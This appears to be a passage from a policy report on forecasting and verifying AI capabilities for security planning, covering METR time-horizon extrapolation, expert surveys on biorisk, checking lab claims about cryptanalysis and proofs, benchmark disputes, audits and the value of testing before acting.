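The National Academies' finding on virus design was out of date within six months. A navy buying a submarine it will use for forty years needs some idea of when AI will gain capabilities that it lacks today. Analysts can extrapolate a measured trend, ask experts for a date, or ask forecasters a conditional question, such as how likely an epidemic would be if AI could do a certain task.

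These methods help with different parts of a conditional analysis. A trend can give a rough date for the "if". A survey of experts gives a range of dates, and the analyst can check whether the recommendation changes across that range. A conditional question is about how much the "if" would change the "then", regardless of the date.

### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The best-known trend comes from METR, which times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If *h* is the horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

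1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

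METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, but with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had almost run out of tasks that the best models failed, and it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

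METR added longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

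### A worked extrapolation

Suppose an analyst in early 2026 wanted to know when AI would have an even chance of completing a month of software work, about 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, going from a horizon *h* to a longer one *H* takes

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*) days

The target is 31 times longer than Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, which is just under five doublings. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, so models would reach the target about 650 days after Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, or in September 2027.

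The doubling time has its own confidence interval, from 107 to 161 days. With the longest starting horizon and the fastest doubling, the date moves up to January 2027. With the shortest horizon and the slowest doubling, it moves back to June 2028. That range is a little too wide, since both estimates are unlikely to be off by that much in the same direction. But it leaves out another choice the analyst has to make, which is how many years of data to use:

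| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 | Even odds on a month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

METR's November result of about a work week is close to the 37 hours in the middle row. The match may be partly luck, because METR had changed its tasks by then and had mostly estimated, not measured, how long the new ones take people.

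Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised that to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 hours as her 80th. By March she thought the forecast was much too conservative.

Errors in the horizons themselves have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about five months. In March 2026 METR fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons. The largest correction, 20%, would move a date by about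 six weeks.

Some doublings can also be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

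### From software to submarines

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and require no knowledge of a particular workplace, and most can be scored by a computer. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of economically valuable work. In its November tests, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Models are improving at this too, with Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" when every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

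The investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap using data OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own employees' tasks. By his calculation, which Faisal reports, AI could do real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. If real work followed the same trend with a lag, a 41-fold gap would mean a delay of about 23 months. But nobody has shown that it does, and an analyst who assumed so would be making another capability assumption.

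A network break-in is the security task that most resembles METR's tasks. If the length of task that AI has an even chance of completing had doubled every 131 days from Opus 4.5 onward, it would have reached 20 hours, the length of AISI's "The Last Ones", in about August 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had completed that task in six of ten attempts by May, a few months earlier than the trend predicted. The trend would still have been a useful guide, but it could not have been used to predict when AI would be effective against a company that actively defends itself.

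METR's method can't be applied to finding submarines, because it requires timing people who can do the task, and no expert can reliably find a quiet submarine in the open ocean, given any number of hours. Much of the work might also be a search through enormous quantities of sensor data, which METR would count as a short task repeated many times. An analyst can still use the software trend to estimate when AI might write the program that interprets the sonar, but not to determine whether the sonar contains a detectable signal. In laboratory work, a task's length can be a poor measure of its difficulty, since a procedure may take three weeks because cells grow slowly.

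### A trend that bent

Extrapolation also assumes that the trend will continue, and in November 2026 OpenAI published evidence of a trend that had not continued. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for 13 OpenAI models trained since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Until February 2026, pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR now gives a range of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even if the ratio is four, anyone who had extended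 the old line would have expected the next year's progress to take four years.

It is less clear that the new, steeper line will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Consistent with this, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, extending the steep line would be as wrong as extending the flat one. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small.

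A faster fall in loss also needn't mean that models gained abilities faster. Techkoll reports that two broad indexes of capability, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no break at that point. Capability can also rise with little change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later o3 model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning.

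Capability trends have also steepened. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. So a slow trend is weak grounds for telling a government that a capability is ten years away, particularly if researchers are trying new methods.

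### Asking experts for a date

When there is no trend to extend, analysts usually ask people who know the field. RAND's 2026 review of forecasts of general AI, by Sarma and colleagues, shows how much the answers depend on the wording. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some gap makes sense, because employers may keep human workers after machines could replace them, but 69 years is hard to explain that way. Both dates were also much later in the previous year's survey, at 2060 and 2164.

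A security analysis that cites "experts" for a date of 2047 could have cited the same experts for 2116, because they gave the two dates in answer to different questions. The analyst should report the question along with the answer, and check which question is relevant to the argument. For example, an argument that a rival's AI could threaten submarines doesn't require AI that can replace every worker.

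More specific questions remove some of this confusion but not all of the disagreement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel of experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. More than 13 years before that deadline, an OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

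One surprise can't show that the doubters were badly calibrated, since events with a 30% chance do happen. Sarma and colleagues say the field has hardly any resolved forecasts to judge its methods by, and little independent checking of the models that influence policy. The forecasts that have resolved are also a biased sample. If an expert predicts a capability for 2035 and it arrives in 2026, the mistake is clear right away, but if it won't arrive until 2050, nobody will know before 2035. Recent experience will therefore make forecasters look too cautious, even if they are too bold just as often.

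### What if AI matched the best virologists?

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. They also estimated what that chance would be if AI had certain capabilities, and when AI would gain them.

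The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory work. Over ten years, those risks come to about 3% and 14%. Most of the experts expected AI to match such a team on the test only after 2030.

The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group that had helped create the test, then measured how current models performed on it. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. The capability that the experts had discussed as a future one arrived at about the time they were answering the survey.

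The study is good evidence that specialists can be wrong about an "if" by five years or more, and that a test can settle it cheaply. The mistake mattered for their overall estimate of the risk. If *q* is the chance that AI has the capability, the overall yearly risk is roughly

*q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × 0.3%

A forecaster who put *q* at one in ten would estimate the risk at 0.42%. After the test results, *q* is 1 and the estimate is 1.5%, more than three times as high, although only the forecaster's knowledge has changed.

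That last step relies on the 1.5% estimate, which nobody has tested. It is a median opinion about an event that may never happen. Even ten years without such an epidemic would barely favor a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5%, because the chance of seeing no epidemic in that time is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

The experts may also have had a more capable AI than o3 in mind. Someone who expects AI to match the virologists in 2032 may assume that by then it can also run experiments, order materials and correct a novice's technique. In 2025, o3 could pass the test without doing any of that. The eight-week laboratory trial that let novices use o3 was too small to settle how much such a model helps, but its result is a reason not to apply the 1.5% directly to o3.

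Learning that AI passed the test early could reasonably make an expert more alarmed or less. They might conclude that AI is advancing faster than they thought, or that the test was easier than they thought. The best way to find out would be to ask the same people again now that they know the result.

A government could use one of the survey's results without settling this question. The experts judged that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, combined with stronger safeguards on AI models, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. Sarma and colleagues want more questions about how policies would change a risk, because officials can't learn from a probability alone whether anything they do would change it.

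### Forecasts as scenarios

Forecasts can also change what they predict, which Sarma and colleagues call "reflexivity". If governments responded to the 1.5% estimate by screening DNA orders, the risk would fall and the estimate would look too high, even though it had been useful. A prediction that a rival will have some weapon by 2030 can instead become more likely to come true, if both countries respond by spending more on building it. Some forecasters even have a motive to influence events this way. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with a stake in AI companies could use prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, to make general AI look closer or further off than they believe it is. Markets on distant dates attract few traders, so a rich trader can move the price.

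For these reasons, they advise officials to treat a forecast the way military planners treat an invasion of Taiwan, which they prepare for because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without first agreeing on its probability. Officials should also decide in advance what would make them reconsider, like the signposts in assumption-based planning. Two suggested triggers are an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI doing more than half of AI research. Either would mean that plans that assume general AI will arrive slowly need revision.

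A trigger is only useful if someone checks for it, and the checks may need to be more frequent than officials expect. Once AI succeeds half the time at projects that take people one work week, METR's trend implies that it would succeed as often at two-week projects in under four months. Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if the most important capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. Officials would also have to say in advance whether a trigger requires AI to complete such projects half the time or dependably.

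### Does a date for general AI help?

Most published forecasts are about general AI, while most security analyses depend on one task. It is fair to object that these forecasts are little help in predicting when AI will be able to do that task. AI is much better at some things than others, and Sarma and colleagues expect that dangerous capabilities may come before general AI, however it is defined. The virology result is a clear case, because a planner who expected the danger in 2047 would have been more than twenty years late.

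General AI does not guarantee the specific capability either. A machine that outperformed people at every task would presumably analyze sonar better than any person, but people can't find these submarines, so the machine could do better than they do and still fail to find them.

General forecasts are more relevant when the capability would have to come from research that AI might accelerate, as in OpenAI's scenario of undersea sensing that advances ten times faster, because the date when AI can do research helps determine when the speed-up starts. Forecasts of that date can change quickly. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's entire human research staff before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all expected this in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).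 They changed their minds mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The forecast is about AI research, which happens mostly on computers. A new sensor also needs trials at sea, and the time they take could easily matter more than whether the AI arrives in 2027 or 2029.

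## Who can check a claim when the evidence is secret or the source is interested?

Much of the evidence about how fast AI is improving comes from the companies that sell it. OpenAI, for example, measured the pretraining loss of its own models on its own code, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. These companies know the most about what their models can do, but they have a lot to gain from what people believe. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies preparing for potentially record-breaking share offerings while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. Both have a reason to exaggerate how useful their models are to customers and to play down how much they could help criminals.

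A company could remove doubt about a dangerous capability by publishing its evidence, but the evidence may help others cause harm. For example, publishing a working attack on a bank's encryption would prove that the attack is possible, but thieves could then use it.

### What each kind of check leaves to trust

Some ways of checking a claim require much less trust than others. This table starts with the least:

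| Kind of check | What an outsider still has to trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | That the checking program works, and that the formal statement means what people think it means | OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory |
| Public result that others can repeat | That somebody competent has repeated it | Anthropic's attack on HAWK |
| Private demonstration to a competent body | The body's skill, its motives and its account of what it saw | The encryption weaknesses of December 2026 |
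| Audit | The auditor, and the records the company provided | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| The developer's own report | The developer | Most scores that companies announce with a new model |

This ranking is approximate, because an auditor with full access to a laboratory may learn more than an official who watches one demonstration. The strongest check, a proof, is available only for mathematical claims, so it cannot establish that an AI will find a submarine.

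Checking that a result is correct doesn't show how it was produced. A proof is equally valid whether an AI found it alone in an afternoon or a hundred mathematicians steered the AI for a year. An analyst who wants to know what AI can do needs to know which of these happened, and outsiders usually have only the developer's word for it.

### An attack that anyone could run

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed *digital signature* method, which lets a computer check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (2026) reports that the Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and gave it mostly nontechnical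 guidance.

The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. But the point of HAWK was its efficiency, and its designers would have had to double the size of its keys to restore the lost security.

Anyone could check Anthropic's attack on HAWK by running the code the company published. Anthropic had already sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Publishing the attack was safe because nobody was using HAWK yet.

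Anthropic's second result was much harder to check. Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere, but the attack would still take about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it. The model took about a week to devise the method, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls checking the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones.

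Outsiders could repeat the attack on HAWK, but they could not reproduce how the model discovered it because Anthropic had not released the model. They also had to rely on Anthropic to learn how often the model had tried and failed.

### The weaknesses that nobody would name

Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with an immediate real-world effect, and something close to that happened within months.

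On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. It urged the operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum* encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The move includes making an inventory of older algorithms and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can update (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, 2026).

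Three days later, the companies gave a few more details in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

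Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had by then confirmed the finding. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. But the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, and the article mentions no British test. Whitehouse's statement is a second check if British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, but it mostly repeats the first check if they only read an American summary.

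An outsider could still reasonably conclude that the weaknesses were real. Two competing companies and the agencies of two governments said so, and the companies moved the deadline for replacing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. That decision is stronger evidence than a statement because replacing encryption years early is expensive, even if the companies would have had to do it eventually.

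Outsiders had to guess at most of the rest, including which algorithms were weak, how much computing an attack would take, and whether another government already had such an attack. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that 256-bit *elliptic curves*, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA, an older method, might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected, in a post that Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The *Financial Times* then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*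 (2026).

Otto's article connected the NSA's warning to papers that Anthropic had published two days earlier about a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Whitehouse said the next day that the two discoveries were "not in the same ballpark". Readers who believed they were connected might have delayed adopting the standards, even though the NSA was recommending them.

Investors had no better evidence about the attack than anyone else, so Bitcoin's price reflected their fears. Constantin reported in *Prince: 'assume anything that uses RSA'* (2026) that Bitcoin fell to a two-year low, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that shares in cybersecurity companies soared. The fear made sense if Valsorda was right, because Bitcoin's owners authorize payments with a 256-bit elliptic curve.

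### When the checker has interests too

The people best able to settle these arguments took little part in them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, issued only one statement that week, and it named no algorithms. Soghoian wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government, and he wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk.

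The NSA is competent to judge an attack on encryption, but it has a stake in the result. It protects American networks and also reads other countries' messages, so it may want to use a weakness as well as repair it. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses. He also cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency reportedly proposed that any further work require security clearances and give it a "first look" at the findings, which would let it help decide who else could check them.

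There is a good case for some secrecy, because organizations need years to replace their encryption and publishing the attack would help anyone who wanted to use it in the meantime. But secrecy is hard to maintain once officials give advice, because guidance specific enough to follow also reveals something about what is weak. This is how Valsorda could make his inference.

A laboratory can sometimes prove that it has an attack without revealing how it works. Suppose a skeptic creates a new pair of keys, publishes one, keeps the other secret, and challenges the laboratory to forge her signature on a message she chooses. The chance of guessing a secret 256-bit key is about one in 10⁷⁷, so a forgery would be convincing. She would still learn almost nothing about the method.

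The skeptic would still learn which kind of signature is weak, and anyone she told would know where to look for the attack. The challenge also works only if the attack takes little enough computation to carry out. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve with the best publicly known method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ would be a major discovery, and cryptographers would call the curve "broken", but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish it. The laboratory could break a smaller curve instead, but the skeptic would then have to trust that the result extrapolates to the full-sized one.

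### A proof that still needed a committee

In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof, found by AI, that the pure quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the company had no reason to hide the proof. A computer had checked it, but a committee of five outside experts also examined it and accepted it in November.

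A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that somebody wrote down the right conclusion. Green notes that machine-checkable proofs are very sensitive to how people formulate the theorem, and that judging the formulation often takes an expert. A statement about whole numbers is fairly easy to express in formal language, but it is much harder to express what it means for a quantum theory to exist.

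In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee of Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that the earlier human work on which the proof rests had not received proper credit, a problem no proof checker would have detected. This affects the capability claim as well as the mathematicians' reputations, because an AI that completes a long human effort has shown a different capability from one that starts with nothing.

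The committee members put their names to their judgment, and a mathematician who disagrees can point to a step in the proof. Only a small group of people can check the December weaknesses that way.

### Who paid for the test, and which model took it

Most capability claims rest on test scores, which are easier to distort than proofs. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded it. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back, and this became known in January 2025. OpenAI's promise not to train models on them was only verbal. Some mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved, and Epoch admitted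 that it should have been more open.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the announced one, OpenAI had probably let the earlier model use more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. But the undisclosed funding and access made it hard for outsiders to tell an innocent explanation from a guilty one.

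That same month, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The votes were real, but they were for an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the model Meta released to the public. LMArena then tested the public model, which came 32nd. Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tried out 27 private versions on the site before the launch. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about two standard errors too high by chance.

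In both cases, outsiders found the discrepancy by testing the model the company had released. They can't test unreleased models, and the December weaknesses came from such models.

### Inspectors in the laboratory

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for continuous testing by organizations outside the leading laboratories, such as AISI, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Epoch AI. Such organizations can be only partly independent, as Epoch's FrontierMath contract shows. The RAND report itself is not fully independent either, since language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, with people directing and checking them.

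Outside testers see only what a company shows them, unless a law entitles them to more. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could miss several models, since a developer may release a new one every few months. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with financial auditors, the auditors will also have a reason to please their clients.

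Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. None had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine unreleased models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and the length of task that AI can finish will grow 32-fold in that time if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

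Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposed outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that established companies will help write rules that newer rivals can't afford to follow. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Large companies might also persuade the regulator to adopt tests that suit their own models.

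Lawmakers can reduce the cost to newcomers by exempting them. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But a small company can also build a dangerous model. Inspection can still be useful even though Anthropic has an interest in the rules, but that interest is a good reason for somebody else to write the details.

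Inspectors can also lose their independence after they arrive. People who work inside a laboratory for years depend on it for access and perhaps for their next job. They would probably also have to keep its secrets, so the public might get their conclusions without the evidence, as it did in December. Their conclusions would be more credible if the law let them publish disagreements without the company's permission. The dispute over the X-ray laser might have gone differently if Roy Woodruff had been able to send his letters.

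### Showing a rival that you can't do something

Rival states have no common regulator, and they often most want to know what the other side can't do. A state can show that it has a capability by using it once, as with a nuclear test, but it would have to rule out every hidden program to show that it lacks one.

Suppose the United States wanted to convince Russia that its AI could not find Russian submarines. It could invite Russian experts to watch its best model fail on sonar recordings. The Russians would wonder whether it was the best model, whether the operators had tried hard enough, and whether the US Navy had better recordings. To settle these doubts, the Americans would have to hand over the model and the recordings, which might teach Russia how to hide its own submarines or find American ones. Even then, Russia could not be sure that no better model existed, because models are files,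 which are easy to copy and hide.

A state may also prefer to leave its rivals in doubt. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond if he kept inspectors out.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look for another way to reassure rivals who might fear that AI will give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, the power to get its way in every area indefinitely. They say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is possible, but as in the sabotage argument, the fear alone could lead to war. The United States could try to show that it would not use such an advantage to threaten another country's survival.

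Rivals would have good reasons to doubt the promise. Breaking it would damage America's reputation, but its leaders might accept that in exchange for lasting dominance. The leaders who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds once they had the power. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten others in this way. A rival would then need to verify that the option was gone, which again means proving that something does not exist.

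Uncertainty about capabilities makes a rival easier to reassure. Suppose a rival would start a war only if it saw more than a 10% chance that the United States would destroy it. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will refrain from war only if it puts the chance of misuse at 10% or less. If it sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, it will refrain even if it puts the chance of misuse as high as 40%, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. An American company that boasted of being close to building AI that would give this advantage could remove much of the rival's doubt, even if the boast was false.

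### Testing a foreign ministry's AI

Governments are also exploring language models for their own diplomacy and military planning. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 on evaluating AI for this kind of work. Their search would not have found classified tests. Governments have strategic reasons to conceal how they use AI, and their suppliers have commercial reasons to keep quiet about failures, so the most important uses are the least visible.

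Even an evaluator with full access would find it hard to define success. A government may want security, trade and reelection at once. Nobody can observe what would have happened if it had made a different offer, and the effects of the offer it made may take years to appear. Pozniak and Sania suggest breaking the work into smaller tasks that evaluators can check, and leaving people to combine the results.

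They propose letting outsiders examine a system under conditions that protect sensitive information. Developers could also release *system cards*, documents that describe a model's properties, with the details that would harm national security redacted. Evaluators could use invented crises in place of classified ones and run the system in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment set up for the audit.

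Suppose a ministry uses AI to summarize a rival's speeches. Evaluators could write a set of fictional speeches, include a small change of position, and check whether the summary mentions it. The test would have a right answer and require no classified material. It would not show whether the ministry negotiates better with the system than without it. Evaluators would also have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model, and find out which allies use the same model, because one fault could mislead them all in the same way.

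## How sure must one be before acting?

A government that has run tests and pressed developers for evidence will usually still be unsure whether an AI can do what the government fears. It still has to decide whether to act, and how sure it needs to be depends on the action. It needs much less confidence to ask a company to register a model than to bomb a data center.

### Weighing the odds against the cost

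Let *p* be the probability that the capability is real, *H* the harm that a measure would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the measure. On average, the measure is worth taking if

*p* × *H* > *C*

which is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *C*/*H*.

In a hypothetical case, officials fear that AI can black out cities by hacking power companies. They could install manual controls at substations for $2 billion. If AI has the capability, the controls would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, a figure that already allows for the chance that nobody attacks. The controls are therefore worth buying only if *p*, the probability that AI has the capability, is above 2/5, or 0.4. The officials put *p* at 0.2, so the controls would prevent $1 billion of harm on average, which is less than they cost. Two officials who put *p* at 0.05 and 0.35 don't need to settle their disagreement before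 deciding, because both estimates are below 0.4.

The officials could also pay for a test. Suppose it comes out positive 80% of the time if the capability is real (80% sensitivity) and negative 90% of the time if it is not (90% specificity). The chance of a true positive is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance of a false positive is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After a positive result, the probability that the capability is real is 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67. After a negative result, it is 0.04/0.76, or about 0.05.

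The officials should buy the controls only after a positive result. That happens 24% of the time, and the average gain is then 0.67 × 5 − 2, or $1.33 billion. The test is therefore worth up to 0.24 × 1.33, or $0.32 billion. Its value depends heavily on where the officials start:

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
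| 5% | 30% | 1% | Nothing |
| 20% | 67% | 5% | $0.32 billion |
| 40% | 84% | 13% | $0.84 billion |
| 60% | 92% | 25% | $0.36 billion |
| 80% | 97% | 47% | Nothing |

A positive result would not raise a 5% probability to 40%, and a negative result would not lower an 80% probability to 40%. In either case the test cannot change the decision, so it is not worth paying for.

The quality of the test matters too. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a model that has it may still fail if the testers elicit it poorly. If weak elicitation cut the test's sensitivity from 80% to 40%, the test would be worth only $0.08 billion to officials who start at 20%.

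### Delay, irreversible harm and cheap measures

These figures assume the test takes no time. Suppose instead that it takes a year and that, if the capability is real, attackers do $1 billion of the preventable harm during that year. Controls bought afterward would prevent only $4 billion, and the value of the test would fall by half, to $0.16 billion. If attackers would do $2 billion of the harm during the year, the test is worth nothing. In that case, officials who had started at 50% should buy the controls at once, for an average gain of $0.5 billion, because waiting for the result would gain them only $0.3 billion.

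The officials may also be able to start construction and cancel it later. Suppose the first year of construction costs $0.2 billion and they can stop if the test result is negative. Starting construction while the test runs is then worth about $0.17 billion, before subtracting the cost of the test, even though waiting for the test would be worth nothing.

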